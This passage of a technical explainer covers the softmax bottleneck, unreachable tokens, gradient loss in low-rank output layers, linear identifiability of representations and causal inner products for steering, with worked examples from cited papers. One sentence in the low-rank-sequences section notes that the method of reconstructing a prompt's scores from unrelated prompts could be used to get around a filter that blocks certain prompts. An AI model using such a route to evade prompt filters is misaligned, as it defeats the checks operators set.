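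The toy output layer from the first section, with the rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 1) for "purr", "smile" and "table", meets this condition. For the activation h = (5, 2), the log-probability of "smile" minus that of "purr" is h₂ − h₁ = −3, and for "table" minus "purr" it is h₂ − 2h₁ = −8. Subtracting the second from the first gives h₁ = 5, and the first then gives h₂ = 2. A layer with the rows (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, 2) also has full column rank but fails the stronger condition, because the first number of h raises all three scores equally. We can therefore read that number from the scores but not from the probabilities.

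Anyone who collects the full scores for many more than d varied contexts can also find d, which is the rank of the matrix of those scores. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) cites earlier work that used this structure to extract information about models through their public interfaces. Without W, an outsider can determine the activations only up to an invertible change of coordinates.

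### The softmax bottleneck

A probability distribution over V tokens has V − 1 free numbers, and h supplies only d. The missing freedom takes the form of fixed relations between the probabilities. Suppose a list n has entries that add up to zero and satisfies Wᵀn = 0. Then

Σ nᵢ ln pᵢ = n·(Wh) − z Σ nᵢ = 0

for every activation h. There are at least V − d − 1 independent lists of this kind, which is 124,159 for Llama-3.1-8B.

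The same limit applies to a whole set of contexts. If we stack the activations for N contexts as the rows of a matrix H, the scores form the N × V matrix L = HWᵀ, whose rank is at most d. Converting the scores to log-probabilities subtracts one constant per row of L. Every row of the log-probability matrix is a linear combination of the d columns of W and a vector of ones, so the matrix has rank at most d + 1.

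Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017) showed in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* that if the matrix of true log-probabilities has a rank above d + 1, no network with this kind of output layer can match the true distribution in every context, however powerful its earlier layers are. They conjectured that the matrix for natural language has a rank this high.

Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, say that a rank of at most d + 1 is also sufficient for an exact match when no true probability is zero, but that isn't quite right. Suppose d = 1 and two contexts have the true distributions (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) and (1/4, 1/2, 1/4). The matrix of log-probabilities has two rows, so its rank is at most 2, which meets the condition. But when h is a single number, the log-odds of the first and second tokens against the third are h(w₁ − w₃) and h(w₂ − w₃), so the pairs for different contexts must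 be multiples of each other. Here the pairs are (ln 2, 0) and (0, ln 2), which are not multiples, so the model can't match both distributions exactly.

A model with d-dimensional activations can produce a matrix of log-probabilities exactly when the matrix has rank at most d after we subtract each row's mean from its entries. The condition is necessary because this subtraction turns any model's log-probabilities into HW₀ᵀ, where H contains the activations and W₀ is the output matrix W with its average row subtracted from every row. It is sufficient because we can factor any matrix of rank at most d and use the factors as the activations and the output layer.

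The exact rank of the true log-probability matrix is a poor guide to how well a model can do, because the matrix could have a very high rank and still be close to a matrix of rank d.

### A token that can never come first

The smallest example has three tokens, one dimension and W = (1, 0, −1). The scores are h, 0 and −h.

| h | First token | Middle token | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95.0% | 4.7% | 0.2% |
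| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| −1 | 9.0% | 24.5% | 66.5% |

The list n = (1, −2, 1) adds up to zero and satisfies Wᵀn = 0, so ln p₁ − 2 ln p₂ + ln p₃ = 0, or

p₂² = p₁p₃.

The probability of the middle token is the geometric mean of the other two, so it can't be larger than both. At h = 0 all three are equal, and at any other h one of the other tokens is more likely. If the true distribution is (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), the best this layer can do is give each token a probability of one third.

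In 2020, Demeter and colleagues found the general rule for larger layers without a bias term, as Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022) recount in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*. A token can never be the sole top choice if its row w lies in the convex hull of the other rows, which is the set of all their weighted averages. If w = Σ αᵢwᵢ, where the weights αᵢ are non-negative and add up to 1, then the token's score for an activation h is Σ αᵢ(wᵢ·h), a weighted average of other tokens' scores, so it can't exceed all of them. Conversely, if w lies outside the hull, some plane separates it from the other rows, and an activation perpendicular to that plane, pointing towards w's side, gives the token the highest score.

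When d = 1, the points lie on a line and only the two end points are outside the hull of the rest, so at most two tokens can ever be the sole top choice. With two dimensions, this restriction can disappear. Godey and Artzi prove that, for any vocabulary size and any d of at least 2, some W and activations give the most likely token of every context its correct probability to any desired precision.

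We can see this by spacing the rows of W evenly around a circle. No point on a circle is an average of the others, so every token can be the most likely. When h is zero, all tokens have probability 1/V. As h grows in the direction of a token's row, that token's probability rises continuously towards 1. The most likely token always has a probability of at least 1/V, so some length of h gives it the right probability.

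The two results are compatible because the first concerns a particular W and the second is that a good W exists. In two dimensions, a layer for four tokens can produce only 12 of the 24 possible rankings. Each of the six pairs of tokens ties along one line through the origin, and the six lines divide the plane into 12 sectors, one for each ranking. Changing W changes which 12 rankings are possible. If one row of W lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, its token never ranks first. If the four rows are the corners of a convex quadrilateral, each token ranks first in some of the 12.

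The circle works in exact arithmetic, but no real model could use it for a large vocabulary. With 128,256 tokens, neighbouring rows would be about 0.00005 radians apart, and giving one token a probability of 90% would require an activation about 2.4 billion times as long as a row. Rounding to bfloat16 would also make many of the rows identical.

A bias term, which adds a fixed number to each token's score, can also let a token outscore all the others when it otherwise couldn't. In the one-dimensional example, adding 0.5 to the middle token's score puts it first whenever h is between −0.5 and 0.5, but its probability never exceeds about 45%.

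### Unreachable tokens in real models

Grivas and colleagues searched 150 public models for tokens that no activation could put first. For each token, they started with the token's own row as the activation. If another token scored higher, they reflected the activation across the plane where the two tie, and repeated this up to 2,500 times. For the few tokens that never came first, they solved a linear programme that either finds a suitable activation or proves that none exists. They kept every entry of the activation between −100 and 100, because real activations can't be arbitrarily large.

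None of the seven language models, which included BERT and GPT-2, had an unreachable token, but 13 of the 143 translation models did. All 13 were among 32 models released by Helsinki NLP, which had 512 dimensions and a bias term. The number of dimensions doesn't explain the difference, because another 82 models, from Edinburgh, had about as many dimensions and also a bias, and none of them had unreachable tokens. Most of the unreachable tokens were single characters or garbled fragments. Only two were word stems, "erecti" and a Russian stem meaning "preliminary", and both came from rare ways of splitting a word.

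Few tokens are unreachable, because a point in a high-dimensional space is rarely an average of other points. With 10,000 rows of random numbers, Grivas and colleagues expected no unreachable tokens once d was above 30. Current language models have thousands of dimensions, so unreachable tokens are unlikely, but testing one set of weights doesn't show whether another set has any.

Reachability in this sense is also necessary but not sufficient for some text to make a token the model's top choice, since an activation that puts the token first may exist without any text producing it. An unreachable token can still appear in the output when the model samples from its probabilities instead of always taking the top choice.

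Before sampling, software often discards every token below some probability to avoid nonsense. If the bottleneck has given a poor token a higher probability than a good one, no threshold can keep the good one and discard the poor one. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) uses W to work out which tokens' probabilities may contain such errors.

When h minimizes the average loss for a context, Wᵀp equals Wᵀp*, where p* is the true distribution. In the one-dimensional example, this means p₁ − p₃ equals the true difference. If the model gives p₁ − p₃ = 0.5, the first token's true probability must be at least 0.5, but either of the other tokens could have a true probability of zero. This assumes that training has found the best h for the context, which a real model only approximates.

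### How close can a low-rank layer get?

Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, tested how much of a model's error the bottleneck could explain, using Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, whose training text is public. For a string in this text, the empirical distribution gives the share of the string's occurrences that each token follows. A model that could represent any function would minimise its training loss by reproducing these shares.

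Most strings of more than a few words occur only once, so Izzo sampled evenly from groups of strings with different lengths and frequencies. This gave about 84,000 strings, which together occur about 254 billion times. He then fitted a low-rank model to their distributions. The model was unrestricted in that each string got its own vector, which no transformer had to compute from the text. Each vector had 2,560 numbers, matching the width of the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, and one output matrix turned the vectors into scores.

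This fit came much closer to the empirical distributions than any trained model did, including models with wider output layers. So for these strings, a rank limit of 2,560 explains little of the gap between model and data. Izzo concludes that the conjecture of Yang and colleagues doesn't hold, but a close approximate fit doesn't rule out a high exact rank.

The fit was also an easier task than the models' because its output matrix only had to work for 84,000 strings, while each Pythia model made about 300 billion predictions during training with a single W. Izzo leaves open whether a low-rank fit would remain good with more strings.

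Basri and Jacobs (2026), in *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*, require correct probabilities only for the m most likely tokens. They prove that even a random output matrix allows this for rather large m, and their experiments on random and trained matrices support the result. They also derive upper limits on how many probabilities any trained matrix can specify.

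A rough calculation shows why a random matrix can do so well. Suppose we want to give 100 chosen tokens equal probability and the rest almost none. With 4,096 dimensions, the 100 tokens' rows are independent, so the right inverse gives an activation that sets all 100 scores to any number s we choose. If the rows have length 1 and are nearly perpendicular, this activation is about 10s long. Every other token gets a random score with a standard deviation of about 10s/√4096, or 0.16s. With s = 14.3, each chosen token has an exponentiated score of about 1.6 million. The average for the other 128,156 tokens is about 12, so together they get about 1% of the probability.

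The method fails for larger m because the activation gets longer and some other tokens score high by chance. By the same estimate, it can't keep the rest at 1% for 300 tokens. A trained W could do better or worse, depending on whether the tokens that belong together have suitable rows.

### The cost in training gradients

Godey and Artzi think a narrow output layer mainly hurts training. Training adjusts the network using the gradient of the loss. For one prediction, the gradient with respect to the scores is g = p − y, where y has a 1 for the token that actually came next and zeros elsewhere. The earlier layers receive Wᵀg, which has d numbers instead of V. Any part of g in the kernel of Wᵀ never reaches them.

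In the one-dimensional example with the true distribution (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), the average of g at h = 0 is about (0.23, −0.47, 0.23). If we could change the scores freely, we would raise the middle one and lower the others. But Wᵀg = 0.23 − 0.23 = 0, so the earlier layers receive no signal.

Godey and Artzi measured how much of g is lost in five model families, including GPT-2, Llama 3 and Qwen 3, on 10,000 web documents. The part of g in the kernel of Wᵀ was 95% to 99% as long as g. The surviving part is perpendicular to this one, so by Pythagoras' theorem its length is between √(1 − 0.99²) and √(1 − 0.95²) times that of g, or about 14% to 31%. This agrees with the reported cosines of 0.1 to 0.3 between g and its surviving part. Godey and Artzi describe the result as losing 95% to 99% of the training signal, which makes the surviving part sound smaller than it is. A random subspace with 4,096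 of 128,256 dimensions would keep about 18% of the length. They point out that a well-chosen subspace could keep far more, because relatively few directions contain 50% to 70% of the signal.

It is less clear how much of the loss is avoidable. For a fixed W, Wᵀg is the exact gradient with respect to h, and no small change in h can move the scores along the missing directions. The loss is measured against a model that could adjust every score independently. W is also updated using all of g, since its gradient is ghᵀ.

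To measure the effect on training, Godey and Artzi trained eight models of about 2 billion parameters on 11 billion tokens, with a vocabulary of 49,152. All eight used the same transformer, 4,096 numbers wide, but each output layer was a product of two matrices that limited its rank to D, which ranged from 32 to 4,096 across the models. The model with D = 4,096 reached the final loss of the model with D = 32 after 700 million tokens, about a sixteenth of the training. Even between D = 2,048 and D = 4,096, the average score on standard tests differed by 0.55 points.

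Lowering D restricts both the gradients and the distributions that a model can express, so this experiment doesn't separate the two effects. Godey and Artzi therefore built an artificial language in which each text repeats one randomly chosen symbol. Two dimensions are enough to express this language, by the circle argument. They trained a transformer with 576 dimensions on 41 million tokens of it. The model learned the task for small vocabularies, but with 131,072 symbols it didn't learn properly at any learning rate they tried.

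This is fairly good evidence that training can fail even when the model can express the solution. It doesn't show that the loss of gradient is the only cause, because a larger vocabulary also makes each symbol rarer. With the same amount of text, each symbol appears about 40,000 times in a vocabulary of 1,024 but about 300 times in a vocabulary of 131,072. Three attempts to reduce the loss of gradient in ordinary models, including one that pushed the columns of W towards being perpendicular, all slowed training.

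### Changing the output layer

Several designs remove the rank limit by making the log-probabilities depend nonlinearly on h. Yang and colleagues proposed averaging the probabilities from several softmaxes. *Sigsoftmax* (2018) and *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck via Learnable Monotonic Pointwise Non-linearities* (2019) changed the function that turns scores into probabilities. An increasing function that treats every token alike can break relations such as p₂² = p₁p₃, but it can't change the order of the tokens, so the middle token of the one-dimensional example would still never come first.

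*MultiHashFormer* (Xue, Yamaguchi and Aletras, 2026) replaces the V rows with a code that gives each token a short sequence of numbers, such as (12, 40, 56), which the model predicts one at a time. Each of the H prediction steps has its own d-dimensional vector, so by the earlier argument the rank limit for log-probabilities rises from d + 1 to at most Hd + 1. At about 1 billion parameters, a version with three numbers per token beat a standard model of the same size on eight of ten tests. The design also changes how the model reads its input, so these results don't show that the higher rank caused the improvement.

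Godey and Artzi object that none of the earlier designs addresses the gradient. Whatever function turns h into scores, it has only d inputs, so at most d independent directions of g can affect h. In *Copy-Paste Language Models* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) they added a route around this limit. Alongside the usual output layer, the model can point to an earlier position in the text and copy the token there. The final probabilities are

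p = (1 − λ)p_output + λp_copy,

where the model chooses λ for each prediction. The copying scores depend on the activations at all earlier positions, so training also sends gradients directly to those. In the one-dimensional example, the middle token can now come first if it appears earlier in the text and λ is large enough.

At 1.7 billion parameters, full-attention models with this addition reached the final loss of standard models 1.25 times faster. With attention limited to the last 256 tokens, they were twice as fast, but there the copying also gives the model access to text it otherwise couldn't see. About 60% of the tokens in the training text had already appeared in the preceding 4,000 or so, so a built-in way of copying would probably help even without a bottleneck. The models also got better at predicting tokens they didn't copy, as we would expect from Godey and Artzi's explanation,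 but better use of context could have the same effect.

### Low rank over longer sequences

The limits so far apply to predicting a single next token. Golowich and colleagues looked for low rank in a model's predictions over longer continuations. In their matrix, each row is a history (a text so far), and each column pairs a future (a possible continuation) with a single token. Each entry is that token's score after the history followed by the future, minus the average score of all tokens.

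The shape of W doesn't imply that this matrix has low rank. The columns for one future form a block of rank at most d. Another future leads to different activations, so its block can raise the rank by up to d. With enough futures, only the number of histories limits the rank.

The researchers took up to 10,000 histories and as many futures from text collections, and kept the 50 most likely tokens for each future. In a range of open models, a low-rank matrix approximated the scores well. For OLMo-7b, they tried ranks from 5 to 500. The error fell as the rank increased, and it fell in much the same way when they used matrices with 2 to 16 times fewer entries. The low-rank structure was absent at the start of training but appeared early.

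"Low rank" here describes a gradual decline in the singular values, with no sharp cut-off. In OLMo-7b, the i-th singular value was roughly proportional to 1/i^0.54. If 10,000 singular values followed this rule exactly, the first 500 would account for only about three quarters of the sum of their squares.

The approximation is good enough to generate text. Golowich and colleagues wrote the row for one prompt as a weighted sum of the rows for unrelated or nonsensical prompts. They gave OLMo-1b only those other prompts, each followed by the text generated so far, and combined its scores using the same weights. The combined scores produced a coherent continuation of the original prompt and matched the model's own predictions more closely than earlier training checkpoints did. Someone could use this method to get around a filter that blocks certain prompts.

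Golowich and colleagues prove that the distributions with exactly low rank in this sense are those that a simple recurrent network can generate. The network updates a short vector with a linear map that depends on the latest token. Such a network can copy a sequence, so low rank doesn't restrict a model to simple texts.

### One prediction and many tokens

A language model generates text one token at a time, and the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities at each step. Conversely, the probabilities of all possible texts determine the probabilities at every step that can occur. So if the bottleneck makes the prediction at any such step inexact, the distribution over texts is inexact too, and adding more tokens can't correct it.

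But different texts can express the same content. In the one-dimensional example, suppose the first token means "yes" and the last means "no", and a model should output each half the time. A single prediction can't do this, because equal probabilities for "yes" and "no" force the middle token to have the same probability, so each gets a third. If the middle token is a filler such as "um", after which the model predicts again, "yes" and "no" remain equally likely, and the chance of no answer after ten tokens is 1 in 59,049.

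Unreachable tokens also matter less when a model generates several tokens. A translation model that can never rank "erecti" first can still spell it with shorter tokens. In principle, two tokens that the model can rank first are enough to encode any message in binary, as long as the later activations represent the rest of the message.

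## Does a model's behaviour determine its concept vectors?

Two models can behave identically, giving the same next-token probabilities for every text, and still have different concept vectors. This is because many different pairs of output layer W and activation h produce the same probabilities. Someone who also knows W can usually work out h from the probabilities.

### A change of basis that doesn't affect the output

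The score of token i is wᵢ·h, where wᵢ is row i of W. Take any invertible d × d matrix M. Replace every activation h by Mh and every token vector wᵢ by M⁻ᵀwᵢ, where M⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse of M. The new score is

(M⁻ᵀwᵢ)·(Mh) = wᵢᵀM⁻¹Mh = wᵢ·h,

so all scores and probabilities stay the same. We can also add the same vector to every wᵢ, as Park and colleagues point out, because this raises all the scores for a text equally and the softmax ignores it.

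Suppose a model with two dimensions has these token vectors:

- "king": (−1, 0)
- "queen": (0, 1)
- "roi": (0, −1)
- "reine": (1, 0).

"Queen" minus "king" and "reine" minus "roi" both equal (1, 1), which is the female direction. "Roi" minus "king" and "reine" minus "queen" both equal (1, −1), which is the French direction. The two directions are perpendicular. They also work as steering vectors here. Adding (1, 1) to the activation raises the log-odds of "queen" against "king" by 2 and leaves the log-odds of "roi" against "king" unchanged.

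Now let M be the diagonal matrix with entries 10 and 0.1. The steering vectors become (10, 0.1) and (10, −0.1), which are 1.1 degrees apart. The token directions become (0.1, 10) and (0.1, −10), which are almost opposite. But adding (10, 0.1) still raises the log-odds of "queen" by 0.1 × 10 + 10 × 0.1 = 2 and has no effect on the choice of language.

A model's behaviour therefore does not determine the angle between two concept vectors, their lengths, the directions of greatest variance or the effective rank of the activations. If the covariance matrix Σ of the activations is invertible, choosing M = Σ^(−1/2) gives every direction the same variance and raises the effective rank to d without changing the output.

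Other properties don't depend on the basis. If h = Az, the new activations are MAz, and MA has the same rank and kernel as A. The strengths z stay the same, so the number of active concepts does too. Linear probes also work equally well if we replace each probe b by M⁻ᵀb. (A penalty on the length of the probe can favour one basis, since b and M⁻ᵀb have different lengths.)

### Does a real transformer have all of this freedom?

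The main obstacle to using the new basis in a transformer with the same architecture is normalisation. Let x be the running vector before the final normalisation. In a model such as Llama, this step rescales x to length √d, giving n(x), and then multiplies each entry by a learned number called a gain. If D is the diagonal matrix of gains, the output layer receives h = Dn(x).

For h, normalisation doesn't restrict the angles. In the example, we only need to multiply the two gains by 10 and 0.1 and divide the columns of W by the same numbers. For a general M, all lengths and angles depend on MᵀM, because (Mh)·(Mh′) = hᵀMᵀMh′. If no gain is zero, the spectral theorem lets us write

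DMᵀMD = QᵀE²Q,

where Q is a rotation or reflection and E is a diagonal matrix with positive entries. If we apply Q to the running vector and use E as the gains, the output layer receives EQn(x) = EQD⁻¹h. These vectors have the same lengths and angles as Mh. The earlier modules can adapt to Q, because they read from the running vector and write to it through matrices that can absorb the change.

The running vector x has much less freedom. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have length 1.41 after normalisation. If we first multiply them by M, they become (10, 0) and (0, 0.1), and normalisation again gives both the length 1.41. Multiplying by M⁻¹ should now restore the original vectors, but it gives (0.14, 0) and (0, 14.1). The scores for one text shrink by a factor of ten, and those for the other grow by the same factor. A linear change of basis avoids this only if it multiplies every length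 by the same amount, and such a change preserves angles. (In GPT-2, where normalisation also subtracts the mean of the entries, the change must also respect the direction (1, …, 1).)

Normalisation divides the running vector by its length, and the length of a sum of concept vectors depends on the angles between them, so those angles affect the computation. Some models also tie their weights, using the same matrix W to embed tokens and to score them. This reduces the freedom to change W, because any change also alters the model's input.

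### Why identical predictions imply a linear relation

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) prove in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* that if two models make the same predictions and their vectors meet a certain condition, a matrix M describes any difference between their last-layer vectors.

Suppose two models have the same width d, the same vocabulary and the same next-token probabilities for every text. For a given text, let the first model have the activation h and token vectors wᵢ, and let the second have h′ and wᵢ′. We choose one token, numbered 0, as a reference. The softmax divides all probabilities by the same sum, which cancels in a ratio, so

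(wᵢ − w₀)·h = ln(pᵢ/p₀) = (wᵢ′ − w₀′)·h′.

Now take d tokens for which the differences wᵢ − w₀ are independent, and make these differences the columns of a matrix L. Let L′ contain the corresponding differences from the second model. The d equations together are Lᵀh = L′ᵀh′. Since L is invertible,

h = Mh′, where M = L⁻ᵀL′ᵀ.

L and L′ contain only token vectors, so M is the same for every text. If the first model's activations span all d dimensions, M must have rank d, because its image contains all of them. It is therefore invertible, and the second model's activations also span the whole space. Substituting h = Mh′ into the first equation then gives

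wᵢ − w₀ = M⁻ᵀ(wᵢ′ − w₀′).

So the two models differ only by a change of basis and a vector added to all token vectors. This result is called linear identifiability. The diversity condition is the requirement that the activations and the token-vector differences each span all d dimensions. The requirement on token-vector differences is the same one we found earlier for recovering h from the probabilities. Roeder and colleagues use a slightly different version of the diversity condition, in which L and L′ are both invertible.

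Roeder and colleagues note that random initial weights satisfy their condition with probability one. But L may still be nearly singular, in which case two models with almost identical predictions can have very different activations.

If the first model has h = Az, then the second has h′ = M⁻¹Az. It represents the same concepts at the same strengths, using the vectors M⁻¹aᵢ instead of aᵢ. The predictions therefore determine whether the last layer has a linear representation of a given list of concepts, but not the angles between the concepts. (Whether the list itself is unique is a separate question, which depends on sparsity.)

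Roeder and colleagues trained a word model with two-dimensional representations twice, then fitted a linear map that aligned the two sets of vectors. They report that the vectors of different trained models come closer to being linearly related with more data, larger networks and longer training. These results apply to the vectors that enter the softmax, not to those in earlier layers, where two models might compute the same result in different ways.

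### Models of different widths

In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025) remove the requirements of diversity and equal width. Let F be the space spanned by a model's activations and G the space spanned by its token-vector differences. The probabilities are unaffected by any part of an activation that is perpendicular to G, and by any part of a token-vector difference that is perpendicular to F.

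For example, suppose every activation has the form (h₁, h₂, 0) and every token-vector difference has the form (u, 0, v). Their dot product is uh₁, so h₂ and v don't affect the output. A one-dimensional model could make the same predictions using only h₁ and u. So could a model that replaces h₂ with its cube or with random noise. If h₂ indicates whether the text is in French, a linear probe can read this in the original model but may fail in the others.

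In general, let S be the projection of G onto F, and T the projection of F onto G. S and T have the same dimension, which Marconato and colleagues call the effective complexity of the model. In the example it is 1. This dimension equals the rank of the matrix of log-ratios ln(pᵢ/p₀) over all texts and tokens, so the predictions alone determine it.

They prove that two models of any widths have identical next-token distributions exactly when two conditions hold. The models must have the same effective complexity, and compatible invertible linear maps must relate the components of their activations in S and the components of their token-vector differences in T. The components outside S and T can differ in any way, including nonlinearly.

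### Linear properties that all equivalent models share

Which linear properties must then be common to every model with the same predictions? Marconato and colleagues study properties that connect a text with a question about it. Take the text "All roads lead to Rome" followed by "Is the text written in English?". Let h be the activation at the end of the text, h_q the activation after the question, and u the vector for "yes" minus the vector for "no". The model represents this question linearly if, for some matrix A_q and vector a_q,

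u·h_q = u·(A_qh + a_q)

for every text. The left side is the log-odds of "yes" against "no". The right side equals b·h + c, where b = A_qᵀu and c = u·a_q. A linear probe can therefore predict, before the question appears, how the model will answer it. The prediction concerns the model's answer, which may be wrong.

The all-or-none theorem requires u to lie in T and b to lie in S. If one model then has the linear property, so does every other model with the same next-token distribution. Since b lies in S, the reading b·h depends only on the part of h in S. In any other model with the same distribution, the corresponding part of the activation is an invertible linear transformation of this part, so another linear probe gives the same reading. The log-odds after the question are also the same, because they are part of the model's predictions.

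The condition on b excludes cases such as the French indicator h₂, where the probe depends on something that doesn't affect the next-token predictions. If diversity holds, S and T are both the whole space, so the conditions hold automatically. The theorem also covers questions with more than two answers, where a space of token-vector differences replaces u.

Parallel word differences have a similar interpretation. "Easy" minus "easiest" is parallel to "lucky" minus "luckiest" within T exactly when the log-ratios of the two pairs are proportional for every text:

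ln(p("easy")/p("easiest")) = β · ln(p("lucky")/p("luckiest")),

with the same non-zero β each time. Equivalent models must share this parallelism within T, but their full token vectors needn't be parallel.

Researchers often see parallel differences when they plot full vectors along the directions of greatest variance. Marconato and colleagues reason that large components outside S and T would dominate such plots and hide the pattern. These components therefore seem to be small in trained models. The models may satisfy the diversity condition at their chosen width, or training may tend to produce solutions with small components, but identical predictions alone don't explain why the components are small.

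### Nearly identical predictions

Two separately trained models never make exactly the same predictions. Even with unlimited data, a model of fixed width may be unable to match the true distribution, and the softmax gives every token a positive probability, including tokens that can't occur.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a common measure of how much two models' predictions differ. For one text it is Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/pᵢ′), and we average this over texts. It is zero only when the distributions are identical. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that two models can have a KL divergence as small as we like and still have activations that are far from linearly related.

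A small version of the construction has four tokens, a, b, c and d, and four texts, each of which makes a different token the most likely. In the first model, the activations for these texts are (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), and each token vector is ρ times the activation for its text. The second model swaps the places of b and c. The activation for a's text stays at (1, 0), but the activation for c's text moves from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). No linear map can do this, because a linear map that fixes (1, 0) also fixes (−1, 0).

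Both models prefer the right token for every text, and they disagree only about unlikely ones. For the text that favours a, the first model gives ln(p_b/p_c) = ρ and the second gives −ρ. The KL divergence is

ρ(1 − e^(−ρ)) / (e^ρ + 2 + e^(−ρ)),

which is about 0.13 for ρ = 3 and 0.0005 for ρ = 10. As ρ grows, the disagreement about the log-ratio gets larger, but the KL divergence weights it by probabilities that shrink much faster. Linear identifiability depends on all the log-ratios, including those between tokens that almost never occur.

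Nielsen and colleagues simulated a construction of this kind. As they increased the length of the token vectors from 3 to 18, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation between the two sets of activations, which is 1 if an invertible linear map relates them, never rose above 0.001.

They also trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and gave them two-dimensional representations. The cluster of trucks lay between automobiles and ships in one training run, and between automobiles and horses in another. The two models had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but their mean canonical correlation was only 0.55. This shows that equal performance doesn't guarantee similar representations. However, the models' predictions weren't nearly equal, since the KL divergence between them was about 1.1, higher than in any of the simulated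 pairs. Two dimensions also force the classes into an order around a circle, which a wider representation wouldn't do.

A different measure of distance does give a guarantee of similar representations. For each token, Nielsen and colleagues divide its log-probability by the standard deviation, across texts, of its log-ratio with a reference token, then measure how much the difference between the two models' scaled values varies across texts. They repeat this with texts and tokens exchanged, and take the largest result. The full definition adds small terms to make it a proper distance. If the distance is at most ε, then under some further conditions the dissimilarity of the representations, on a scale where 0 means they match, is at most 2dε.

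This bound is too weak to use on a large model. With d = 4,096, it is informative only if ε is below about 0.00012. But the measured dissimilarities follow the distance more broadly. In tests on artificial data with 4 to 18 classes, Nielsen and colleagues trained 20 networks at each of several hidden-layer widths from 16 to 256. The wider networks had distributions closer to one another by this measure, and more similar representations.

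It isn't clear how far this problem affects language models. Many texts have several plausible continuations, so training data constrain more of the log-ratios than a single correct image label does. But in any one context, almost every token in the vocabulary has a negligible probability.

### From probing to steering

If the predictions don't determine the angles between concepts, we need another rule for comparing concepts. Park and colleagues call two concepts causally separable if they can vary independently. Male/female and English/French are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English/French and English/Russian are not, because a word can't be both French and Russian. Park and colleagues propose measuring angles so that separable concepts are always perpendicular.

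This rule also connects probing with steering. Let g be the shared direction of token differences such as "queen" minus "king". The log-odds of "queen" against "king" are then a positive multiple of g·h, so g is a linear probe for the choice between them. Let g₂ be the direction of a separable concept, such as English/French. A good steering vector s for male/female should change the first reading but not the second, which means that

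s·g > 0 and s·g₂ = 0.

Park and colleagues define a causal inner product ⟨g, g₂⟩ = gᵀCg₂, where C is a symmetric positive definite matrix that makes this product zero for every pair of separable concepts. Multiplying a concept's probe g by C then gives a steering vector s = Cg for that concept. The product s·g = gᵀCg is positive because C is positive definite, and s·g₂ = gᵀCg₂ is zero whenever the two concepts are separable. If g and the directions of d − 1 concepts separable from this one form a basis, s can have no other direction.

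To estimate C, they assume that learning whether a random vocabulary word is French tells us little about whether it is male or female. They use the formula

C = Cov(w)⁻¹,

where Cov(w) is the covariance matrix of the token vectors, with every token counted equally. The assumption leaves d numbers in C undetermined, and they have no principle for the particular choice that gives this formula. The inverse exists only if the covariance matrix has full rank, which means that the token-vector differences span all d dimensions. This is again the token half of the diversity condition.

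In the example with "king" and "queen", the covariance matrix is half the identity, so the female and French directions are perpendicular by either measure. After the change of basis, it is diagonal with entries 0.005 and 50, and its inverse has entries 200 and 0.02. The causal inner product of (0.1, 10) and (0.1, −10) is

200 × 0.01 − 0.02 × 100 = 0,

so the directions are still perpendicular by this measure, although the ordinary angle between them is now about 179 degrees. This works for every M, because the change in Cov(w)⁻¹ cancels the change in the token vectors. With diversity, all models of equal width and identical predictions therefore agree on these angles.

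But other measures are also independent of the basis. Ying and colleagues, for example, compared truth probes using b₁ᵀΣb₂, where Σ is the covariance of the activations. Their measure depends on which concepts occur together in a set of texts, while the causal inner product depends on the vocabulary. We can't choose between them by requiring that angles be independent of the basis.

### Tests on LLaMA-2 and Gemma

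Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2-7B, using between 4 and 63 word pairs for each. They estimated each concept's direction from all but one of its pairs, then compared the difference between the words in the remaining pair with that direction. For 26 of the concepts, these held-out differences were much better aligned with the direction than differences between random words. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part, such as "bus" and "seats".

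Under the causal inner product, most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular, while related ones, such as different verb forms, were not. The nearly perpendicular pairs are weak evidence, because random directions in 4,096 dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway. The related pairs are more informative. The researchers also applied the steering vectors for two separable concepts to the whole vocabulary and found that the readings were uncorrelated. This isn't an independent check, because with C = Cov(w)⁻¹ the covariance of these readings is exactly the causal inner product of the two concepts.

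The predicted link between probing and steering held in their examples. The French/Spanish direction, calculated from word pairs alone, separated activations for French and Spanish Wikipedia texts, but the male/female direction did not. They multiplied the male/female direction by C and added the result to the activation for "Long live the". At a strength of 0.2, "queen" replaced "king" as the most likely next word. At 0.4, "king" was no longer among the top five. Steering along this direction had little effect on the choice between "king" and "King".

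In LLaMA-2, most separable concepts were also nearly perpendicular under the ordinary dot product, but the direction from frequent to rare words overlapped heavily with many unrelated concepts. In Gemma-2B, the causal inner product still reflected the concepts' meanings, but the ordinary dot product didn't. Park and colleagues suggest this may be because Gemma uses the same vectors to embed tokens and to score them. These experiments all concern the last layer, and the covariance of the token vectors gives no direct information about angles in earlier layers.

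### Why training might make concepts linear

Identical predictions can explain why two models share a linear property, but not why either has it. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) propose an explanation based on a simplified model of language.

In this model, m concepts are each either present or absent, and every combination of concepts corresponds to a different token. A text fixes some concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but leaves gender open, so the next token may be "king" or "queen". The probability of each token depends only on the concepts the text fixes.

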